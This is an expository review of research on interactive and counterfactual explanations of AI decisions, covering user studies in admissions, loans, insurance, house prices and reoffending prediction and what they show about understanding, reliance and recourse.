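# Interactive explanations of AI decisions and whether users can act on what they explore

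## What interactive explanations are and what acting on them requires

An interactive explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, and its content changes in response to what the user selects, alters or asks. A letter in which a bank lists its reasons for refusing a loan is a static explanation because its content is fixed. If the bank instead offers a web page where the applicant can raise the income figure and see whether the refusal turns into an approval, the explanation is interactive. Researchers study both kinds within explainable AI (XAI), a field that exists because many accurate AI systems are too complicated to follow for the people who use them or live with their decisions.

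An interactive explanation explains a model, which is a procedure that computes a prediction or a decision from a set of values. The values are the model's inputs (also called features), and the result is its output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small model on records of American law students. Its inputs are a student's earlier grade average, score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and race, and its output is a prediction of the student's average grade in the first year. The model computes this prediction using 40 artificial neurons and 941 numerical weights. Even in a model this small, a student who read all the weights would learn almost nothing about why the prediction was low.

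In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz review 91 publications on the interfaces that present such explanations. They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's observation that interfaces for free exploration work best when users can change or influence the inputs. This could mean two things. An applicant can type a different income on the screen, or can change the income the bank has on file by earning more or getting a mistake corrected, which may take a year or prove impossible. An actionable input is one that the user can change in the second way. A tool can let users adjust every input on screen even if none of them is actionable.

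### Questions, layers and counterfactuals

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a bank refused their application wants to know why it refused rather than approved. Designers of interactive explanations distinguish several types of question, four of which recur throughout the literature. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and the model outputs a refusal. A Why explanation gives the inputs that produced the refusal. A Why Not explanation identifies what kept the application from being approved. For a What If explanation, the applicant supplies a changed input, say an income of £40,000, and the system computes the new output. For a How To explanation, the applicant names the output they want, and the system looks for inputs that would produce it. With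 What If, the user does the searching and may learn nothing useful if they try the wrong inputs. Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, offered What If only for the top-level conclusion of their phone application, because users had no meaningful way to change the sensor readings behind it.

In a drill-down, the user opens an explanation step by step, from the conclusion to the intermediate judgments and then to the raw data. In a loan case, the user might go from "refused" to "repayments too high for this income" and then to the payslips and existing debts behind that judgment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a hypothetical system in which users can combine such steps freely with other questions. A user could, for example, ask for a more detailed account restricted to women over 50. In the paper's sample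 dialogue, the user asks why an image classifier labelled a picture as it did, gets an explanation, then edits the background out of the picture and resubmits it to check whether the explanation still holds. This last step is a What If question, which, unlike drilling down, tests the explanation against the model's behaviour.

How To questions have attracted most of the mathematics, under the name of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. The standard example comes from Wachter and colleagues: the bank refused the loan because the applicant's annual income was £30,000, and with an income of £45,000 it would have made an offer. Write $x$ for the applicant's actual inputs, $f$ for the model and $y'$ for the wanted output. The counterfactual is then the $x'$ that solves

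$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $d$ is a distance, a rule for how far apart two sets of inputs are. In words: of all the imaginary applicants whom the model would approve, find the one most like the real applicant. To compute it, Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into the quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

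The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a miss counts. The computer solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The model does not change. Runs from different random starting points can give different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often help a person more than the single closest one.

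The result then depends almost entirely on the distance measure. For example, the model predicts that a white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3 will score well below the average first-year grade. Wachter and colleagues used three distance measures to compute what would have to differ for the prediction to be average.

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
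| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, no rescaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, rescaled by each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, rescaled by each input's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so no real student would match the first answer. It arises because the sum gives a point of grade average the same weight as a point on the exam, though students' exam scores differ by many points and their grade averages by very few. The distance that Wachter and colleagues prefer, shown in the last row, divides the change in each input by that input's typical deviation from the median in the data (the median absolute deviation) and adds up the results. Using it also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation easy to understand, such as "with an LSAT score of 34.9, the prediction would have been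 average."

For a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the same method returned a counterfactual with an LSAT score of 33.5 and race changed to white. The student might retake the exam, but the change of race is useless as advice. It is still evidence for a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part.

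This definition is still in use, but researchers still disagree about what counts as close. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) objects that the scales of different inputs can rarely be compared in a meaningful way. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a field divided between methods that change as few inputs as possible and methods that allow many changes so long as the total stays small. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures distance by how many inputs differ and collects all the equally close cases with a different output, instead of picking one. An applicant who wants to act needs to know how much effort a change would take, which none of these distances quite measures. An extra £5,000 of income may be easy for one person to earn and out of reach for another.

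The formula also treats the inputs as independent, so that income can rise while everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it partly by pointing to errors in the data. The defence works well for errors, since a mistyped income has no effect on the recorded job, but it is weaker when a person's circumstances change. Someone who raises their income by changing employer also goes back to zero years in the job, which may make the model's decision less favourable.

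### What user studies have found about interactivity

Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations on human users. They group the techniques by their role in the process of understanding. Roughly, an explanation is selective if the user chooses which parts of it to see, mutable if the user can change something and observe the consequences, and dialogic if the user and the system exchange questions and answers. For example, a user might hide all but the two most important reasons for a refusal (selective), enter a different income (mutable), or ask a chatbot what "insufficient history" means (dialogic).

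Studies have found that interactive explanations seem more useful to users and improve the joint performance of human and AI, but take longer. The studies conflict on how these explanations affect cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) and overconfidence.

Two later experiments suggest one reason for the conflict over effort. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) examined explanations of image-recognition models. Twelve participants said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming because they could control how much they saw. Twelve also found counterfactuals overwhelming, where they edited the image and the explanation changed with it. *SQLucid* (2024) tested a tool that explains database queries, and participants who had all the interactive features reported the lowest cognitive load and highest confidence of any group. The paper attributes this to features that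 link the explanation to the data and show the query's intermediate results. Those features let a person see more of one fixed query. Editing an image probably takes more effort, because the person has to understand a second result and compare it with the first.

In the image study, six of the people who struggled with a static explanation reached a more accurate reading of it by making edits. But a given user may not find the informative edit. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that unsupervised exploration cannot guarantee that people learn what they need, and that the order in which they come across explanations may lead them to inconsistent interpretations. This argument is not an experimental result, but it fits the observation above that What If questions leave the choice of what to try to the person who understands the model least.

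### The person who decides and the person decided about

A judge reading a risk score or a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis has to decide whether to follow the AI. The defendant and the patient are affected by the outcome, as is an applicant whom a bank's software has turned down. The same explanation can be useful to the person deciding and useless to the person affected, or the reverse. The 2025 paper *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* argues that what counts as a good explanation depends on goals, stakeholders and context.

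According to Wachter and colleagues, explanations serve three purposes for the person affected by a decision: understanding it, having grounds to contest it, and learning what would bring a different result in future. The second purpose relates to contestability, the ability to dispute a decision, its data or its reasoning and have someone with authority respond. The third relates to recourse, a change that affected people can make to their own situation to get a different decision. Understanding a decision doesn't guarantee either one. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) found that most work on human-AI interaction stops once users have received an explanation, or occasionally lets them contest the output. They also found that recent research on more active forms of interaction has favoured low-risk areas such as education and leisure over healthcare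 and security.

The two roles are less distinct in experiments. A volunteer who reads a defendant's profile and predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again plays the judge but doesn't sentence anyone. With a phone or a fitness tracker, the user has both roles, because the system draws conclusions about the user, who then has to decide what to do about them.

### What the studies measure

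Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed the study designs in more than 100 papers, and their list of measures is a good guide to what it can mean for an explanation to work. Objective understanding is measured by testing participants. Most often, they predict the model's output for a new case, a task known as forward simulation. Some studies instead ask which change to the inputs would alter the output, or have participants spot the model's errors, pick out its most important inputs or take a quiz. Self-reported understanding is participants' own rating of how well they understand the model. The two measures can differ because people can feel that they understand a model better than they do, which Lai and colleagues call illusory confidence. An interface that responds to every click might well strengthen that feeling, which is one reason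 to distrust a study of interactive explanations that reports only ratings.

Decision accuracy is the share of cases that participants get right with the AI's help, ideally compared with what they and the AI each achieve alone. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Accuracy and overreliance can rise together. For example, if an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor who would get 70 right alone can reach 80 by accepting every output, but will also repeat all 20 of the AI's mistakes. A second doctor who accepts 72 of the 80 correct outputs and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones gets 84 cases right, more than either the first doctor or the AI. Measures of agreement are nevertheless common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the "agreement fraction" and the "switch fraction" among those that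 recent studies report. The first doctor agrees with the AI in all 100 cases and the second in 80, but without a record of when the AI was right, those figures cannot show that the second doctor decides better.

Understanding a model better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A participant could get a perfect score on forward simulation by predicting every output of a model, including its mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the participant would also need to know something about the patient or defendant that the model missed. Reliance also depends on factors such as workload, time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counted how often participants chose to use the AI's predictions, asked them how much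 they relied on the AI, and treated the link between the two measures as a hypothesis to test.

A gain in accuracy may also not come from the explanation, since a good model's prediction helps on its own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore shows participants the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, and recommends checking whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as measuring their confidence and trust. For the same reason, the improvement in joint performance that Bertrand and colleagues report may not be due to the explanations.

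Lai and colleagues limited their survey to human decision makers. None of the measures they tabulate covers whether anyone went on to change a real-world circumstance that the AI used as an input, or got a decision reversed.

### Four questions for every case

Understanding, deciding and acting differ enough that a single verdict on interactive explanations would be of little use. The following order of questions is meant for comparing the cases below and doesn't come from any of the reviews above.

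1. Does the user recognise the input?
2. Can the user vary it on screen in realistic combinations?
3. Can the user change it, or have it corrected, in the world?
4. Does anyone or anything respond?

Users easily recognize what income and exam scores are, but not the spectral entropy of a microphone signal, which measures how evenly a sound's energy spreads across its frequencies. A model for human activity recognition, the task of inferring what a person is doing from sensor data, may depend on this feature. People who don't know what a value refers to can't think of a sensible alternative to try or notice that the recorded value is wrong.

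It is harder to ensure that users explore realistic combinations of values than to give them sliders to move. A model will compute an output for an impossible grade average of 8.4 just as it will for 3.4, and a user who enters such values learns how the model behaves on inputs that no person will ever have. Sensor data make this worse, because a single arm movement changes dozens of values at once, and a slider that changes only one of them doesn't correspond to any real movement.

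Whether users can change an input in real life often depends on who they are and how long they can wait. They cannot change their race, and their age can only increase. In a second example from Wachter and colleagues, a patient learns that their score from a diabetes risk model would have been 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3. The patient may know what insulin is but have no way to set its level, and the formula does not guarantee that a treatment that changed the level would lower the actual risk. Users can also correct inputs that were recorded wrongly, which is sometimes much quicker. Wachter and colleagues expect people to use counterfactuals to check the data for mistakes, and someone whose income is wrong on file can correct it with a payslip without having to earn more.

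Even then, the user's action needs a response. An applicant who has spent a year raising their income to £45,000 needs the bank to run the same model again, because a counterfactual holds only for the model that produced it. Someone who disputes a record needs an official with the power to amend it. On a personal device, the software may respond by recalculating as soon as the owner moves. Judges and doctors can't alter a defendant's age or a patient's history, but they can order a further test or overrule the output, so the response is their own decision.

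## University admissions and counterfactual tables: does control teach people the model?

University admissions should be a favourable case for letting people explore a model, because the inputs, such as grades and exam scores, are familiar. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with an admissions model for an American master's programme. They invented 100 applicants to match a public university's published statistics, and two of the researchers sorted them into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. They then trained a linear model to reproduce the sorting. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines the decision.

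The researchers recruited 199 participants online in 2018, most of whom had little or no knowledge of algorithms. Four of the five groups used a page that showed an applicant's fifteen attributes and the model's decision. Participants could change any attribute and watch the decision update in the two interactive versions, but could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants in the two static ones. One interactive version and one static version also had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. Researchers call this a white-box explanation, while a black-box explanation keeps the model's workings hidden. The fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes.

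A twelve-question quiz then measured objective understanding. Some questions asked how the model would classify a given applicant. Others asked which of two changes would help more, such as raising the verbal or the quantitative score on the graduate entrance exam from 150 to 165. Participants could answer many of these questions by common sense, since anyone would guess that better grades help. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

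| Group | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (of 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that participants with an interactive version answered about two more questions correctly than those with a static one, rated their understanding half a point higher and took 4.75 minutes longer. The averages in the table show a smaller gain on the quiz: 1.5 questions when the model's workings were shown and 1.8 when they were hidden. The larger figure seems to come from a regression that counts the control group among the participants with a static version. The gain is still substantial, and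 people without a degree or much technical experience benefited about as much as others.

Showing participants the model's workings raised their quiz scores by about one question but did not significantly raise their ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made the model look more complicated, which led people to underestimate how well they understood it. Lai and colleagues warn about the opposite problem, illusory confidence.

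Trust hardly differed between the five groups. This is not necessarily a failure, because someone who comes to understand a model may find good reasons to distrust it. In their written answers, some participants objected to a machine making the decision at all, however well they understood it. One wanted an interview to make their case to an admissions officer, a wish for contestability that a better explanation of the model would not satisfy.

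### More control or more examples?

The participants with sliders had more control than the others, but they also had more information. In the static version with the workings hidden, people could look at 20 applicants. Even a statistician could not work out fifteen weights from 20 decisions that each fall into one of only four categories. With sliders, people could create as many applicants as they liked, and the ones they created were more useful. Two applicants picked at random differ in most of their fifteen attributes, so you can learn little about any one attribute by comparing their decisions. A participant who moves a single slider keeps everything else the same and can see what that attribute does. The higher quiz scores could therefore come from control, the number of examples or their quality, and the experiment cannot separate these.

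Sliders added 1.5 correct answers even when participants had the bar chart. Because the model is linear, a patient reader could have worked out its weights from the chart alone, so the gain suggests that a lack of information was not the whole problem. But working out weights from the coloured segments of a bar is tedious, and probably few participants did it for a bonus of at most three dollars.

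Some participants may also have used the sliders to look up answers. Cheng and colleagues say they recorded the time participants spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz questions. If the interface stayed open during the quiz, someone with sliders could enter the applicant from a question and copy down the model's decision. That is a sensible way to use a tool, but it may have taught them nothing they could apply without it.

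Later work has not always separated the effects of control and information. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) had people choose plants to feed to an imaginary alien and find out which combinations kept it healthy. Players who received counterfactuals that took their feedback into account performed better and understood more than players who received no explanation, but the difference could come from the information rather than the control. What If questions do not reliably help, and in a 2009 experiment with an exercise detector, participants learned nothing from them.

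### Counterfactual tables with and without control

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of control by giving everyone the same access to explanations and varying only who set the parameters. Their 64 participants were students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, about half of them computer scientists. Each student worked with ten data points, each with values for six features. The features were labelled only A to F and had no context, so general knowledge was no help. F was a yes-or-no outcome. In the artificial data, A, B and C influenced F, while D and E depended on each other and had no effect on F. The students had 30 minutes to work out these dependencies.

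They did so by looking at counterfactuals for the model's prediction of F. When a student selected a data point and pressed a button, ten counterfactuals appeared beneath it as rows of a table, with dashes for unchanged features. A search for small changes is unlikely to alter D or E, so columns full of dashes were a clue that these features did not matter.

The program searched by making random changes to candidate rows, swapping values between them and keeping those with the lowest loss:

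$$\text{loss}(x') = \text{penalty}(x') + \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\text{span}_i}$$

Here $x$ is the data point and $x'$ is a candidate. As in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, the loss combines a penalty with a distance. In this version, the penalty is 100 if the candidate fails to reverse the prediction and 0 if it succeeds, and the distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's range. This version also adds the weights $w_i$, which determine how much a change in each feature counts. Five sliders controlled the weights of A to E, and a slider at its lowest setting stopped the program from changing that feature.

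The three groups differed only in who controlled these sliders. In the fixed condition, all the weights stayed at their neutral value. In the system-randomised condition, the program chose new settings each time the student asked for counterfactuals, and the student could see the sliders but not move them. In the user-controlled condition, the student set them. Everyone could ask for as many tables as they wanted. Kölmel and colleagues expected the randomised condition to work best because it offers variety without the effort of setting the sliders.

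After the 30 minutes, participants took a ten-point test on which features influenced F, what the model would predict for new data points, and which change would be most likely to reverse a prediction.

| Measure (average) | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points selected plus tables requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Test score (of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
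| Self-reported understanding (of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Control changed what the students did. Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those in the fixed condition and moved on quickly from each data point. Students in the randomised condition stayed longest with each data point and requested the most tables for it, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern in the settings. But test scores and satisfaction with the explanations were almost the same in all three groups. Mental demand and frustration were highest among students with control.

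Those students also blocked features more than twice as often as the random settings did. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as a way of simplifying an overwhelming task, but it might equally be good experimental practice. A student who blocks A, B and C together leaves the program almost no way to reverse the prediction, so an error message is strong evidence that D and E are irrelevant. The logs don't show why students blocked features, but those who could run this test were no better at naming the features that mattered.

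Self-reported understanding was highest in the fixed condition, where students had the least control. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, a form of illusory confidence. A simpler explanation may lie in the statement the students rated, "I understand how the application's algorithm works". An application with five working sliders contains more to understand than one without them, so a student could have grasped the model equally well in both versions and still honestly given the version without sliders a higher rating.

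All students could request the same information, but those with control saw considerably more of it. Students in the fixed condition requested roughly one table per selection, or about 30 tables and 300 counterfactuals. Students with control had both more control and more examples, as the slider users did in the admissions experiment, but this time the combination did not help. One explanation is that each additional example teaches less. People may learn a great deal when they go from 20 applicants to an unlimited number, but very little more from 700 counterfactuals than from 300.

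The two experiments also gave people control over different things. Cheng and colleagues let participants change the applicant's details and see the decision, which is a What If question. The students in Karlsruhe could not enter a value for A and see what happened to F. Their sliders adjusted a search for How To answers, which gave them less direct access to the model. So the 2026 result does not show that control was irrelevant in the admissions study. Researchers could test whether it mattered by pairing each slider user with someone who watches a recording of the same slider movements, so that both see the same examples but only one chooses them.

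### What 64 participants can rule out

With 21 or 22 students in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control, compared with the fixed condition, from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6 points on the ten-point test. The gain from sliders in the admissions study would be about 1.3 to 1.5 points on this scale, so an effect of that size is unlikely, at least for this task and for students like these.

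Control may still have a small benefit. If it raised scores by half a point, about a third of the typical spread between students, a study would need around 150 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. The test may also have been too easy to show a benefit. Students had only three relevant features to find, and average scores were above seven out of ten, so the better students had little room to improve. Kölmel and colleagues call the setting "under-complex". Control could matter more with fifteen inputs than with five, or for people who have never studied a technical subject.

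Of the other results, the effects on frustration and mental demand are large and would probably replicate. The difference in self-reported understanding is barely statistically significant (chance alone would produce a difference this large just under one time in twenty). Because the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, this result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

A much larger study of a related question points the same way. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people an interactive tutorial about AI, a PDF with the same explanatory text but no simulations, or nothing. The tutorials covered subjects such as fairness and bias in datasets, and the interactive versions let people change a parameter and watch the effect. After adjustment for earlier knowledge, PDF readers scored one percentage point lower than users of the interactive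 version, a difference that chance could easily explain. Given the sample size, interactivity is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about seven points.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive simulations are effective, mainly because the interactive group's scores rose between the first test and the second. But people who received no tutorial scored only four points lower than that group, a difference that was also not significant. The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect what people learned, or they may have learned little from any version. The tutorials also taught general ideas about AI, which someone can understand without being able to predict what a particular model will do.

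### Content that helps without control

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) examined what an explanation should contain by comparing people who received no explanation, a placebic one (which has the form of an explanation but no useful content) or an actionable one. In the test phase, the average error per selection was 2.87 with no explanation, 3.05 with a placebic one and 2.52 with an actionable one. Satisfaction with the practice phase did not differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

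Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, separated context from exploration in a study of car insurance. Their 80 participants advised a fictional customer, Marianne, on the price that a model had calculated for her. Everyone saw a set of cards, each showing one input and how much it raised or lowered her price. Participants were also given context, exploration, both or neither. The context was a text on how the model works, an insurance expert's note on why each input matters, and a card stating that the model does not use gender. Participants with exploration could re-sort the cards, for instance to put inputs that Marianne could change, such as her level of cover, ahead of those she couldn't, such as the date of her driving licence. They could also open a page showing the prices she would get for other values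 of an input.

On a quiz of 22 statements, people with the context averaged 15.5 correct answers and people without it averaged 14.3, a difference just short of statistical significance. Exploration made no detectable difference: people averaged 14.7 correct answers with it and 15.1 without it. Both context and exploration significantly increased satisfaction.

This result fits poorly with a simple version of the information confound, because the exploration version gave people extra information (the prices for other values) as well as extra control, and they still learned no more. The quiz may explain why. It tested whether people knew which inputs affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effects would be the same for someone else. Most of the answers were already on the cards or in the text about how to read them. In the admissions quiz, people had to give the model's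 decision on new and altered applicants, which is the information a slider produces. Extra information seems to raise scores when it is relevant to the quiz questions.

Bove and colleagues note that their findings are the opposite of those from the admissions study, where interactivity improved understanding but not what they call satisfaction. They suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any attempt at it pleases them. The two studies conflict less than this comparison implies, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust, and a person can be satisfied with an explanation without trusting the model.

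In a second study, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) used a loan decision and varied the number of counterfactuals. Participants read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance designer whom a model had judged unable to repay a loan. One group saw a single counterfactual. Another saw 23, each with at most two changes to the inputs, such as a smaller loan or a different job. A third group saw the same 23, with buttons for sorting and filtering them and an expert's rating of how feasible each change would be.

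*Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023), a doctoral thesis, reports the full study of 109 participants. Seeing more counterfactuals improved understanding, but having tools to sort them did not. On seven questions that all groups could answer, people with one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers, people with 23 averaged 5.14, and people with 23 and the sorting tools averaged 5.0. A longer test of 14 questions, for the two groups with 23 counterfactuals, also found no benefit from the tools (9.66 against 9.78).

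In their written answers, fifteen people across the two groups with 23 counterfactuals showed that they believed they should combine changes from different ones. One advised Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years. Each counterfactual is complete on its own, so if borrowing less is enough, the ten-year wait is unnecessary. The method also doesn't guarantee that the model would approve the combination. Someone could therefore understand that counterfactuals describe ways to get approved and still make a plan far more demanding than necessary.

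The tools in the third group may have helped with a different task, identifying the most feasible changes. Ten people there managed it, compared with four in the group without the tools. These numbers are small and come from an analysis of free text. The experts' ratings probably helped more than the sorting buttons, since they supplied information that participants could not have worked out themselves. Even with the tools, average satisfaction was only 2.9 on a six-point scale. Bove acknowledges that some of the counterfactuals were unrealistic, including one with a huge change in the loan amount.

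Even with 23 separate examples, people still have to guess what happens between them. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input instead of a single value. For example, a loan applicant might read that the bank would have approved the loan with any income between £45,000 and £50,000, rather than with an income of £45,000, provided the other inputs stayed within their own ranges. This should suit people who want to act, because they can rarely reach an exact figure.

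Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such intervals in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, with 236 people who estimated house prices in the Netherlands. Participants had no control over the explanations. One group received none, a second saw how much each input mattered, a third saw a single counterfactual and a fourth saw an interval counterfactual. Both counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model's estimate to fall by €50,000.

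The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants saw the model's estimate with its explanation and gave their own estimate of the true price. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. The evidence that intervals are better than single counterfactuals is thin, despite the clear superiority claimed in the abstract. The improvement with single counterfactuals narrowly missed significance, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant.

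In the second round, participants saw only the facts about a house and had to predict both the model's estimate and the true price. They saw the correct answers and the explanation only after answering. No group did better than any other on either task, so participants shown intervals did no better than those shown other explanations or none. Röber and colleagues also count the first round as a measure of understanding, but a person can do well in that round by staying close to the estimate on the screen. The second round, a forward simulation task, tests more directly whether people have learned the model.

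The timing of the tests may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Participants in the loan study answered with the explanations in front of them, as people in the admissions study may have done, and better explanations produced better answers. The students in Karlsruhe and the house-price participants in the second round had to apply what they remembered to new cases, and the differences disappeared. Explanations may be more useful for people to consult than to learn from. That could be enough for an applicant dealing with one refusal, who can keep the explanation open while planning.

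In the last round, participants chose for each house whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. People who had seen intervals chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the model was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the extra reliance might have been just as strong with a worse model. Better decisions also require people to reject a model's bad outputs, and experiments on predicting reoffending have found that interactive explanations do too little to help with this.

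## Predicting reoffending: exploring inputs without deciding better

To help decide on pretrial release, probation and parole, courts in the United States use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people predict reoffending better when they can change a defendant's details on screen and see how the model's prediction changes.

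Liu and colleagues used three datasets. ICPSR, from the US Department of Justice, covers 40,551 defendants released before trial. Participants predicted whether each one would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. COMPAS is named after a commercial risk score that became notorious in 2016 after reports of racial bias. It covers 7,214 defendants, and participants predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. BIOS contains short online biographies, and participants guessed which of five professions each person had. The researchers included it because most people have better intuitions about professions than about crime.

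A defendant's profile listed seven attributes, including age, race, sex and criminal record. The model was linear, like the one in the admissions study. Its static explanation coloured each attribute by whether it made a violation more or less likely. The interactive version added a console with a second copy of the profile, which users could change with sliders and menus, and a table of the model's weights. With biographies, users could delete any word and see whether the predicted profession changed.

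For each dataset, the researchers recruited 1,296 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups of 216. Everyone practised on a few examples and then made 20 predictions. One group had no help from the model at any point. Two groups practised with static explanations, and when they made their predictions, one had static explanations again and the other had no help. The other three groups practised with the console, then made their predictions with different support: one had the console, one had static explanations and one had no help.

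Only half of the 20 cases resembled the model's training data. Liu and colleagues trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, then tested both on younger defendants as well. For BIOS, the unfamiliar cases were shorter biographies. Earlier experiments had usually tested people on cases similar to the training data. Models make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases, so people have more to contribute.

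| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would be right half the time in the first two tasks and a fifth of the time in the third.

### More useful to the user, no more accurate

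The console did not improve accuracy. In both reoffending tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six groups, including the one that had no help. With biographies, people did better if they could see the model's predictions as they worked, but static explanations helped as much as interactive ones. On familiar cases, every group in every task did worse than the model would have done alone.

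This null result is stronger evidence than the one from the 64 students in Karlsruhe. By a rough calculation, a difference of five or six percentage points would probably have shown up with 216 people per group.

The console also did not help people reject wrong predictions. On the older ICPSR defendants, people who had it throughout agreed with the model significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Yet in both reoffending tasks, people with the console were more likely to call the model's help useful than people with only static explanations. Participants in the interactive conditions also took longer, a median of 12 minutes against 7.

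To look for a reason, Liu and colleagues asked people in a closing survey which three attributes had mattered most to them. In ICPSR, previous failures to appear, arrests and convictions correlated most closely with what defendants did. People who had used the console were more likely than users of static explanations to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions. In COMPAS, console users named race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases.

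The evidence for this is mixed. In COMPAS, race is among the three attributes most closely correlated with reoffending and the seriousness of the charge is not, so part of the shift was towards a more informative attribute. People may also have named whatever they had seen change the prediction, in which case they were describing the model accurately. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had the console while predicting were wrong more often when they disagreed with the model than people who had the console only for practice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

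Pilot sessions with 15 students, who thought aloud as they worked, suggest a simpler problem. Some students ignored the console unless prompted, and others played with it at length. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues then added a video and a reminder to use the console, but these evidently weren't enough. *Interactivity x Explainability* recommends showing a good static view by default and letting users choose whether to explore further.

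### What a changed prediction can tell a judge

As before, $x$ is the defendant's details and $f$ is the model. Let $y$ be what the defendant goes on to do. The console lets a user find $f(x')$ for any number of imaginary defendants $x'$, but to decide well, they need to know whether $f(x) = y$ for the real one. If raising the age from 27 to 45 changes the prediction from "will violate" to "will not violate", the user learns that the prediction depends on age but is no more certain whether the 27-year-old will turn up in court.

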